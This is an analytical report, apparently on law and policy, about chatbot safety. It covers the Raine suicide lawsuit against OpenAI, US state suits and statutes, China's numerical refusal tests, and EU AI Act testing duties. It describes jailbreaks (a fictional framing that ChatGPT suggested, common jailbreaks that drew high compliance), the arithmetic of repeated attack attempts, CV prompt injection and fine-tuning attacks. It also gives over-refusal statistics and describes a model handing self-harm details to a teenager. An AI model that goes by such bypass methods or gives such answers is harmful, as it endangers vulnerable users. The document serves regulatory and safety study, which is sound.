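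This was technically a jailbreak, even though the chatbot had suggested the words and using them took no skill. But the suggestion matters in court, because OpenAI can hardly call a fictional framing unforeseeable when its own product had just offered one. Even without the suggestion, any developer could easily foresee that users would give fiction as an excuse.

Disguised requests explain only part of what the family alleges. According to its lawyers, in the final conversation Adam stopped disguising what he meant, and ChatGPT acknowledged his meaning but still gave him technical information. OpenAI may be right that he disguised some requests, but it needs to show that those requests produced the answers that mattered. The sealed transcripts should help settle this.

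A jury that rejects misuse as a complete defence can still reduce the damages because of it. California applies comparative fault even to strict liability, so if a jury assigns 30% of the responsibility to a user, the damages fall by 30%. The jury would judge a 16-year-old user by what a reasonably careful 16-year-old with the same knowledge and experience would have done.

Causation may be a bigger obstacle for the family than the circumvention of safeguards. Courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and a death, though there are exceptions. In its answer, OpenAI also raised what it called difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances. The family's complaint quotes him saying he had been suicidal since about the age of 11. The family has to show that ChatGPT contributed substantially to his death, but not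 that it was the only cause.

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred AI developers such as OpenAI from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that others were at fault, so OpenAI can still raise the defence that a user circumvented ChatGPT's safeguards.

### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

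OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the Raines sued. In a passage that the family's lawyers later quoted, the company wrote that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of a model that correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, gives an answer that its safeguards should prevent.

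OpenAI did not explain the cause in that passage. One plausible explanation is that the model's refusal training consisted mostly of short exchanges. A long, intimate conversation would then be unlike anything in that training, and because a model bases each reply on the whole conversation, the earlier text may lead it to continue in the same tone. GPT-4o also had a memory feature that carried personal details from one chat into the next.

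ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken over a long conversation even when the user isn't trying to get around them. This is a greater problem for OpenAI's defence than a deliberate jailbreak would be, because it is hard to call a long conversation misuse of a product built for conversation. According to the complaint, Adam was averaging 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025.

The family's lawyers also cite test results from the GPT-5 safety document that OpenAI published in August 2025. GPT-4o had a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions in single prompts, but only 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts before release. The tests may also have differed in difficulty, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop.

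OpenAI published the statement four months after Adam died and wrote that it had learned about the problem "over time", so the statement doesn't establish what the company knew while he was using ChatGPT. For the negligence claims, the family's lawyers will want internal documents that show this. The lawyers allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o one day before a Google event.

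OpenAI has since updated ChatGPT with help from more than 170 mental health experts. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. The Decoder reported that the share of satisfactory responses in suicide-related conversations rose from 77% to 91%, and that OpenAI put reliability in long, difficult conversations above 95%. OpenAI defined the desired behaviour itself, and about one response in eleven still failed the suicide-related tests. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which OpenAI published in May, announces further changes to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges gradually. OpenAI has also developed tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

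These improvements could help the family in court. California normally prevents plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) its supreme court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases. The Raines could therefore present the updates as proof that a safer design was feasible. OpenAI could answer that in 2024 nobody yet knew how to build it.

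### Whether a chatbot's answer is a product or speech

All of this assumes that product liability law applies to a chatbot's words. American courts have been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to readers who became seriously ill after relying on its mushroom guide. If a court treats ChatGPT's answers like the text of that guide, the Raines' strict liability claims may well fail. A developer could also argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits what a court may punish or order it to block.

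*Garcia v. Character Technologies* produced the first important ruling on these points. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of her claims proceed. The judge was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed the product liability claims where they concerned defects in the app's design rather than ideas expressed in the conversations.

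The distinction between a chatbot's design and its words is useful but hard to apply. Weak age checks and a missing crisis alert are clearly matters of design. So is a refusal that gives way after a hundred messages, but in that case the harm reaches the user through words. The Raines' lawyers have focused on the chatbot's memory, its constant validation and its failure to end conversations, which keeps their case about design as much as possible.

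Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury reached a verdict, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Judge Schulman may find it persuasive but doesn't have to follow it.

### The attorneys general

State attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, began by sending letters. In August 2025, 44 of them warned leading AI companies that they would hold them accountable for knowingly harming children. In September, the attorneys general of California and Delaware told OpenAI, in a letter about deaths linked to its chatbot, that whatever safeguards it had in place had not worked. In December, about forty attorneys general asked OpenAI and other developers to test their models for flattering and delusional responses before release and to let independent auditors examine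 them. The letters imposed no legal duties, but they made it harder for companies to claim later that they had received no warning.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state brought claims for product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, and seeks civil penalties and an order restricting the collection of young children's data. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) retells Adam Raine's story, but much of its criticism concerns safeguards outside the model. Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check and that the paid version accepts whatever age a user enters. Parents get alerts only if the family has linked its accounts, and only in limited situations. A child can avoid these controls without a jailbreak, by entering a false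 age or leaving the account unlinked.

Florida's evidence about the model itself includes tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose researchers posed as teenagers. They found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then produced detailed, personalised plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. The group published its findings in August 2025, before OpenAI introduced parental controls and released its October update. The findings are good evidence of what teenagers could get from ChatGPT when OpenAI was already promoting it widely, but Florida would need newer tests to show that the current model behaves the same way.

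Florida also blames ChatGPT for helping the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The widow of one victim has brought her own suit in federal court. OpenAI has asked that court to dismiss it, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI denies that the conversations revealed a plan, whereas in *Raine* it argues that a user got past its warnings.

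Less than two weeks after Florida sued OpenAI, news emerged that a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating the company. OpenAI said it was cooperating and would engage constructively, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Including Florida's, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims at the same time and may well disagree.

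The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of promising users, especially parents, safety that it did not deliver. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and reinforced delusions. They also allege that some of its guardrails are easy to get around. OpenAI responded that it has industry-leading protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

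In *Raine*, OpenAI can argue that a user who works to bypass a safeguard is partly responsible for the result. But when a state sues over deceptive advertising, a safeguard that is easy to bypass mostly suggests that the advertising was false, no matter who bypassed it. OpenAI's best reply is probably that general statements about safety are not promises that nobody will ever get a harmful answer. The states will have a stronger case if they challenge specific statements, such as the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI gave its app.

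### What the chatbot statutes require

Several states have passed laws without waiting for the courts. New York's companion-chatbot law, in force since November 2025, was an early one. It requires chatbots to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including by referring users to crisis services. The chatbot must also remind users periodically that they aren't talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

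California's SB 243 goes further by requiring operators to have a protocol that prevents suicide and self-harm content as well as referring users to help. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, and from July 2027 they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

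Neither law mentions jailbreaks or specifies how well the protocol must withstand manipulation. New York's "reasonable efforts" could be interpreted to cover obvious evasions, and a Californian court might decide that a measure any teenager can get around does not count as a preventive protocol. On their face, though, the laws require operators to have a protocol, and California's reporting rule covers the number of referrals but not what the chatbot wrote afterward. Under that rule, a company could report more than 100 referrals for a single user, as OpenAI counts them for Adam Raine, without disclosing whether the chatbot also gave that user instructions.

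It is also unclear whether every general assistant counts as a companion chatbot under SB 243, which covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. ChatGPT's memory and conversational style make it a strong candidate, though OpenAI could argue that most people use it for work or study.

Washington and Oregon were among the states that passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026, and both laws again rely on a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Washington's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also restricts manipulative techniques for keeping minors engaged. A crisis protocol does not cover those techniques, because a chatbot can refer a teenager to a hotline and still encourage him to depend on the chatbot.

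A companion chatbot might display a hotline number whenever a user mentions suicide but still answer the user's question. Its operator could probably argue that the chatbot complies with New York's law, but would have a harder time arguing that it complies with California's. A jury in a product liability case could find the same chatbot defective by comparing it with a design that displays the number and withholds the answer.

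## China's numerical tests for refusal

The New York and California chatbot laws require a protocol but set no figure for how often it has to work. Since 2024, China has required any company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public to check that its model refuses at least 95% of one set of questions and no more than 5% of another. The company usually writes both sets itself, so the results are weak evidence of what happens when a user tries to get around a refusal.

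### From the 2023 measures to a filing

The obligations start with the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since August 2023. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and exempt models that a company or university uses only internally. Article 4 bars content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. Article 9 makes the provider responsible, as the producer, for whatever the model generates. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop the output, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities.

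Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover most public chatbots. An app that only calls another provider's filed model needs a simpler registration with a local office. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 apps or functions had registered, according to the internet regulator's latest notice, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Ten months earlier the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

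The measures contain no pass marks. These first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, describes the document as the standard for the assessment under Article 17. A national standard with the same pass marks, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). Its drafters included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, whose own models have to meet it. The "T" marks it as recommended, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from it. But its stated purpose is to support filing and testing, so a company that needs a filing has good reason to follow it.

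In 2026 the authorities added rules related to this framework. TC260 opened a consultation in January on four practice guides, including one on general principles of AI application security (Han Kun Law Offices, *新法规目录 2026年1月*, 2026). The internet regulator published draft rules on digital virtual humans in April (Han Kun Law Offices, *新法规目录 2026年4月*, 2026) and issued final rules on companion services a week later. China still has no general AI law, although its state planning agency said in July that it would speed up work on one (植德律师事务所, *人工智能月刊*, 2026).

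### What the tests count

The national standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including damage to their health, privacy or reputation. The remaining two, inaccurate and unreliable content, apply to sensitive services such as medical information.

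A provider builds three banks of questions around these risks, updates them at least monthly and tests the model on random samples.

| Test | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions covering the 17 risks under core values and discrimination | 300 | At least 95% refused |
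| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions on subjects such as history, ethnicity, gender and health | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A model that refused everything would pass the first two tests, because it would produce no risky content, but it would fail the third. The question banks must cover every language and every type of output that the service offers, so a company can't test a bilingual chatbot only in Chinese.

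The 90% pass mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering, and allows 100 risky answers in 1,000. The provider also needs a library of at least 10,000 banned keywords, updated weekly, and the finished service should let through fewer risky answers than the model alone would.

A more serious weakness is that each test averages results across very different risks. The standard asks for at least 20 questions on each of the 17 risks in the refusal bank. If a bank of 500 contains exactly 20 about terrorism, a model could answer all 20, refuse everything else and score 96%. Similarly, if the content test's bank of 2,000 has 50 questions on each of three risks, a model could fail all 150 and still answer 92.5% of the bank acceptably.

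The refusal bank also need not cover much of what Western developers worry about most. It need not contain questions about suicide methods, which would come under damage to health, and no item on the list of risks names malicious software or biological weapons. A provider could include such questions under terrorism or "other content prohibited by laws". The 2024 document included a general instruction to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons, but attached no test to it, and the requirements of the national standard do not repeat the instruction.

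### Who sets the questions and marks the answers

Under the 2024 document, the provider may run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. It marks each requirement "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and sends the report to the authorities with its filing. If it runs the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal review must sign the report. Missing a pass mark does not automatically lead to rejection, because the provider can explain what it has tried and how it plans to meet the requirement later. The authorities then decide whether that is enough.

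This arrangement lets a company train its model on the test questions. The national standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. That is sensible engineering, but a high score on familiar questions may show only that the model has learned those questions. Monthly updates and random sampling reduce this problem a little. A model that refuses 93% of such questions overall would still pass by chance on about one in ten random samples of 300, and TC260 set no limit on retests.

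The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that Chinese officials were putting their own questions to models before approving them, in addition to using the company's report. The authorities also act after launch. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, they dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules, according to 植德律师事务所.

Neither version of the standard requires the question banks to contain jailbreaks. The model must refuse questions that "obviously induce" illegal content, which would cover crude manipulation but hardly the subtle kind. The national standard does require providers to monitor user input for injection and adversarial attacks, but an assessor checks this by reading the provider's documents and logs and does not have to attack the model. A provider could include known jailbreaks in its refusal bank, but this would make the required 95% refusal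 rate harder to reach, so a provider that wants an easy pass has a reason to leave them out.

### Why 95% is not resistance to an attacker

Suppose a model only just passes, answering 5% of the questions it should refuse, and take that as the chance that any single attempt succeeds. As with the 1% attack described earlier, the risk grows with repetition. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

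1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model scores 95% on the refusal test if each attempt has a 5% chance of success (*p* = 0.05). But the chance of at least one success is 23% with five attempts, slightly more than 50% with fourteen, and about 92% with fifty.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which real attempts seldom are. Models answer some questions much more readily than others. Suppose a model always refuses 90% of the questions in a bank and answers the other 10% half the time. It still answers 5% of the time on average, but someone who picks a question at random and asks it fifty times has only about a 10% chance of getting an answer, because the model never answers most of the questions. An attacker also learns little by repeating the same words if the model tends to respond the same way each time.

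Other departures from independence favour the attacker, who can learn from each refusal and reword the request, so that *p* rises from one attempt to the next. The Gemma model in Karne's experiment resisted 98% of the blunt requests, which would comfortably meet the Chinese pass mark, but only 47% of the indirect ones. Once somebody finds a jailbreak that works reliably, *p* is close to 1 for everyone who copies it, so some testers measure how long an attacker takes to find the first one.

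The provider can also limit *k*. The 2024 document required providers to take measures such as suspension when a user entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. At five attempts a day, our attacker would have a 23% chance of success on the first day and would need ten days to reach 92%. The national standard replaced these numbers with limits that each provider sets and announces. Such limits are probably a better defence against persistent users than another percentage point on the refusal test, but they apply only to attempts that the provider's filters recognise, and people design jailbreaks to look harmless.

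### How Chinese models have performed

DeepSeek helped draft China's national standard, but its R1-0528 model did poorly in an evaluation that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI ran downloaded copies of the models on its own computers, so the result leaves out any filters on DeepSeek's own service. CAISI is also part of the US Commerce Department, which is not neutral about Chinese competitors.

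Cisco, an American networking company, had tested the original R1 in January 2025 with automated attacks built on 50 harmful requests, and the model refused none of them. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B complied with 96% in the same comparison, so weak resistance was not limited to Chinese models. Developers have since replaced the models in both tests, so neither test can show how well the models of late 2026 resist jailbreaks.

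The same companies' models refuse political questions far more often. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, political scientists at Stanford and Princeton, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models in a study published in early 2026. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's Ernie Bot each refused roughly a third of the questions, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did respond, their answers also tended to be shorter and less accurate. A model may avoid a subject because its developer trained it to refuse or because the training data contained little about it, and it is difficult to tell which from the answers.

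These studies used different models, questions and methods, so their percentages can't be compared directly. But their results fit what companies have to measure under the Chinese standard, which is mainly whether models refuse to produce political and discriminatory content in response to undisguised questions.

### Refusal rules as censorship

The main objection to the standard is that it makes companies enforce political censorship. The standard's first category of risk includes harming "the national image", along with terrorism and pornography. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology observes in a note to its translation of the TC260 document that some of the listed risks, such as leaks of personal data, are widely recognised internationally, while others are specific to China's tightly censored internet.

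Censorship begins with the training data. A provider may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy", and it must filter the data it does use. The 2024 document also banned training on information that Chinese law blocks. A model trained this way may give little information about a censored event even if it never refuses a question about it, and a refusal test would not detect the omission.

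The bank of questions that a model should answer appears to discourage refusal. It must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't comply by making its chatbot refuse all political questions. This helps users, since even a censor would consider many questions about Chinese history harmless. But the answers are subject to the same list of risks, and the 2024 document directed providers to guide their models towards "positive" content. A chatbot that recites the official account of a disputed event would satisfy both requirements.

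The standard's drafters argue in its introduction that generative AI has brought many new risks and that China urgently needs a safety baseline. In *生成式人工智能对网络信息内容治理的挑战及其应对*, 杨, 李 and colleagues (2026), a law faculty group at Renmin University, describe China's approach as a middle path between light regulation in America and strict regulation in Europe, giving equal weight to development and security. Because the numbers are published, a small company knows what it has to test before it spends money on a launch. Most of the 31 risks, including discrimination, defamation and invasion of privacy, would concern regulators anywhere.

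These are good arguments for having a written test, but they don't justify the political items on the list. A regulator could keep the question banks, the sampling and the limit on over-refusal and remove the item on the national image. The harder problem is that the technique works equally well for blocking dangerous and political content. Engineers train a model to refuse questions about a massacre much as they train it to refuse questions about nerve agents, and the same classifiers and account suspensions can enforce both. If China added a serious jailbreak test, its chatbots would become safer, but users would lose one way of getting a straight answer about their own history. Anyone drafting a robustness requirement elsewhere therefore has a reason to define the prohibited content narrowly before demanding that refusals withstand manipulation.

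### Counting false refusals

A test for false refusals needs harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, because almost any model will answer a plainly harmless request, such as one for a soup recipe. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts of this kind and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. A typical safe prompt is a question about how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. China's bank of questions that models should answer works in a similar way, since it covers the subjects that an overcautious model is most likely to refuse to discuss.

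For the same reason, a 5% refusal rate on such a bank does not mean that a chatbot refuses 5% of ordinary requests. If a chatbot received a million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and refused 95% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest, it would make 950 correct refusals and 49,950 false ones. About 98% of the refused requests would be harmless. Developers therefore measure false refusals on real traffic as well as on difficult test questions, and the acceptable rate on real traffic is far below 5%.

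Studies that compare many models generally find that safer models also refuse harmless requests more often. The largest well-known test of this is OR-Bench, a collection of 80,000 borderline prompts that Justin Cui and colleagues released in 2024. They ranked 32 models by how often each refused toxic prompts and by how often each refused harmless ones, and the two rankings had a correlation of nearly 0.9. SecureBio's results for GPT-6 Astra, given earlier, fit this pattern.

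Part of this tradeoff comes from choosing a threshold. A classifier scores each request, and its developer chooses the score above which to block. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, a lower threshold blocks more of both, and a developer that wants a safety margin accepts the extra false refusals. A better classifier reduces the overlap, which lets the developer block more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Their successor withstood attacks better and refused about 0.05% of real traffic. The research on refusal triggers mentioned earlier also suggests that better training could remove some false refusals.

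Whether a refusal counts as false depends on who wrote the list of prohibited content. A Chinese provider would record a refusal to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests as correct, though a historian would call it false. If a government publishes a low rate of false refusals, it has shown only that models follow its own list.

Under China's standard, a provider that blocks too many harmless questions nevertheless fails part of its assessment. The EU's ban on nudification has no such protection. Regulators could write a much better list of questions to answer than China's, but if they set a minimum for refusals without a maximum for false refusals, they encourage companies to block whatever looks risky.

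### The 2026 rules on companion services

China's newest rules deal with the danger at issue in *Raine*, a chatbot that becomes a lonely person's confidant. They apply from 15 July 2026 to services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, and they exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the duties. A provider may not generate content that encourages, glorifies or implies suicide or self-harm, manipulate users emotionally, or offer virtual partners or family members to minors. If it detects that a user's life is at risk, it must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This duty to intervene goes well beyond the hotline referrals in the New York and California laws.

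The provider must submit a safety assessment to the provincial internet regulator before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers how the provider identifies and helps users in extreme distress, but the firm's summary of the rules includes no minimum percentage of crises that the provider must detect and no test with disguised requests. Where other laws set no penalty, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. The authorities can also order the provider to close the service, and a large company would lose more from that than from the fine.

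Several companies closed features in response to the rules. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba had announced that their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, would no longer offer custom agents. Both set the closure for 15 July, the day the rules took effect, and Tencent had already removed a similar feature from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June, according to *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长” 专家详解大厂“急刹车”后还有哪些难题* (宋 and 温, 2026). Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told 宋 and 温 that the main reasons were the cost of compliance and uncertainty about the risks. He thought the phrase "continuing emotional interaction" was so vague that companies would rather stop altogether than risk a violation.

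Some of those agents were probably harmful, and Xue himself pointed out that such services can make users emotionally dependent. Others must have been harmless characters that people enjoyed talking to. Closing them all has much the same effect on users as a very large number of false refusals, but it doesn't count toward the 5% limit because a closed feature produces no refusals to measure.

Supporters of the rules see the withdrawals differently. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026), an article on the website of the state news agency Xinhua, quotes the dean of an AI law school who expects the rules to move companies away from maximum immersion and towards healthier products with clear limits. In the same article, the deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which helped draft the refusal standard, calls for more detailed supervision and supporting technical standards. Those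 standards could define emotional interaction and give companion services the numerical tests that the rules now lack.

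## The EU's duties for the most capable general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to test these models against attackers and reduce the risks they find. Most of the large developers have also signed a code of practice in which they promise safeguards that withstand jailbreaking. Neither the Act nor the code specifies how often a safeguard may fail, whereas China gives companies a percentage to reach.

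### Two articles for two sets of products

The duty to test comes from Article 55 of the Act. Article 15, which requires robustness and cybersecurity, applies to high-risk AI systems, meaning tools for sensitive jobs such as assessing creditworthiness, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 55 applies to the general-purpose models on which companies build such tools, but only if the models carry what the Act calls systemic risk.

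Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks CVs and runs on a large model rented from the model's developer. An applicant hides text in her CV that makes the tool rank her first. Article 15 makes the software company responsible for preventing this, since the applicant is an outsider attacking the system. If someone gets the same model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the model's developer is responsible under Article 55.

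| | Article 15 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Main concern | Errors or attacks that make the system work badly | Large-scale harm from a very capable model |
| Detailed rules | Harmonised standards, which are late | Code of Practice, published in July 2025 |
| Applies from | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |

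As an exception to the usual dates for Article 55, developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Which models carry systemic risk

Under the Act's definition, a systemic risk comes from capabilities that only the most advanced models have. It must also affect the EU market significantly and be able to spread through the many products that depend on a model. Nobody can measure this directly, so the Act looks at how much computing went into training. It presumes systemic risk above 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

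operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the 10^25 threshold. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same text takes 6.3 × 10^24, which is below it. A developer can argue that its model carries no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as carrying systemic risk if it considers that model just as capable.

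The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years and urge the Commission to revise the threshold.

Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers they run on (summarised by Georgetown's CSET, 2025). The evaluation must reflect the state of the art and include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing".

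Testing alone doesn't make a model compliant. If a developer red-teams its model diligently, records that a jailbreak produced weapons instructions within an hour, and releases the model anyway, it has probably broken the duty to reduce the risk.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Article 55 leaves most of the practical detail open, so the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice. The drafting took nine months and several rounds of comments. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk.

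Signing the Code is voluntary. CSET describes the main incentive as a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators treat a company that follows the Code as complying with the Act. Under the Act itself, developers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but only European harmonised standards give them the formal presumption.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI signed the safety commitments, according to *AI models’ safety features can be circumvented with poetry, research finds* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* also lists Amazon among the Code's signatories. Meta refused to sign, but it must still comply with Article 55 for any model the article covers, and must show its compliance in some other way.

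### The safety chapter as a procedure

The chapter sets out a process that developers complete before releasing a model and repeat when something important changes. An invented model, Heron, can show how the process works.

Heron's developer starts by identifying risks, which must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; the manipulation of whole populations or important decision-makers; and loss of human control over the model. The developer must also look for others, and the chapter's examples include risks to public mental health and risks from child abuse material and intimate images made without consent. It has to treat these other risks as systemic only if its analysis finds that they are. The Code's demand for jailbreak resistance therefore applies mainly to weapons and hacking. Other laws deal more directly with cases like Grok's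 pictures of undressed people and Adam Raine's conversations.

For each risk, the developer writes scenarios. One of Heron's concerns a biology graduate without laboratory experience who wants to produce a dangerous virus.

The developer then sets acceptance criteria by defining measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that Heron hasn't reached, and explaining which risks it will accept at each tier and why. It must add a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility of "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". If Heron's filter blocks 99% of attacks in the laboratory, the developer can't assume it will block 99% after release.

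The developer then evaluates Heron. Its testers have to draw out as much capability from the model as the people in the scenario could, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks. Refusals at this stage make the model look less capable than it is. The chapter lists them with software bugs as problems testers should find and fix.

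Suppose the tests show that Heron, with its safeguards off, would help the graduate considerably. The developer can withhold the model, or add safeguards and assess the risk again. It may release Heron only once it has determined that the risk is acceptable.

Outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. A developer can skip this step if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must count the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty. After release, the developer must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the chapter's rules of conduct, and it usually can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

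The results go into a Model Report, which the Commission's AI Office should receive by the time the model reaches the market. In the report, the developer justifies the decision to release the model, states the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describes every safeguard and its limitations. The developer also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If Heron is among the developer's most capable models, the developer generally has to update the report every six months. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release, whereas a Chinese provider has to complete its filing before release.

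The public sees much less, because developers publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises the chapter for limiting outside scrutiny this way.

Finally, the developer reports serious incidents. After learning that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. The full report must explain any circumvention of safeguards that contributed to the incident. A jailbreak that someone posts online but nobody uses for harm would probably not count as a serious incident. The developer could still have to update Heron's Model Report if the jailbreak undermines the reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

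### What would prove that a safeguard is robust enough

The central promise, in Measure 5.1, is that safeguards must be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". A fine-tuning attack retrains the model so that it stops refusing. How much that matters depends on who can retrain the model, and under the measure developers must take account of how they release it. An appendix also uses the term "adversarial pressure" for testing, and calls for more thorough tests of a safeguard the more the decision to release the model depends on it.

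"Sufficiently" has to mean enough to keep the risk acceptable, so the resistance required depends on the model. A model that can't provide useful information about viruses could have weak biology filters and still comply. Heron is dangerous without its safeguards, so the case for releasing it depends almost entirely on them.

Heron's developer would need a record of skilled people trying to defeat the safeguards with at least as much time and knowledge as the graduate in the scenario, because a high refusal rate on plain questions would prove little. The record should include how many hours they spent before finding a universal jailbreak, if they found one, and how much accurate detail they then obtained. Accuracy matters because a jailbreak that gets a single crucial step exactly right may be more dangerous than one that makes Heron answer every question badly.

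The developer could also cite its account controls as a safeguard. Suppose testers needed 300 hours to find a universal jailbreak, but monitoring flagged their accounts after ten hours. The developer could argue that a real attacker would have lost access long before succeeding. It would need separate evidence that its bans keep people out, because attackers open new accounts, which testers with special permission never have to do.

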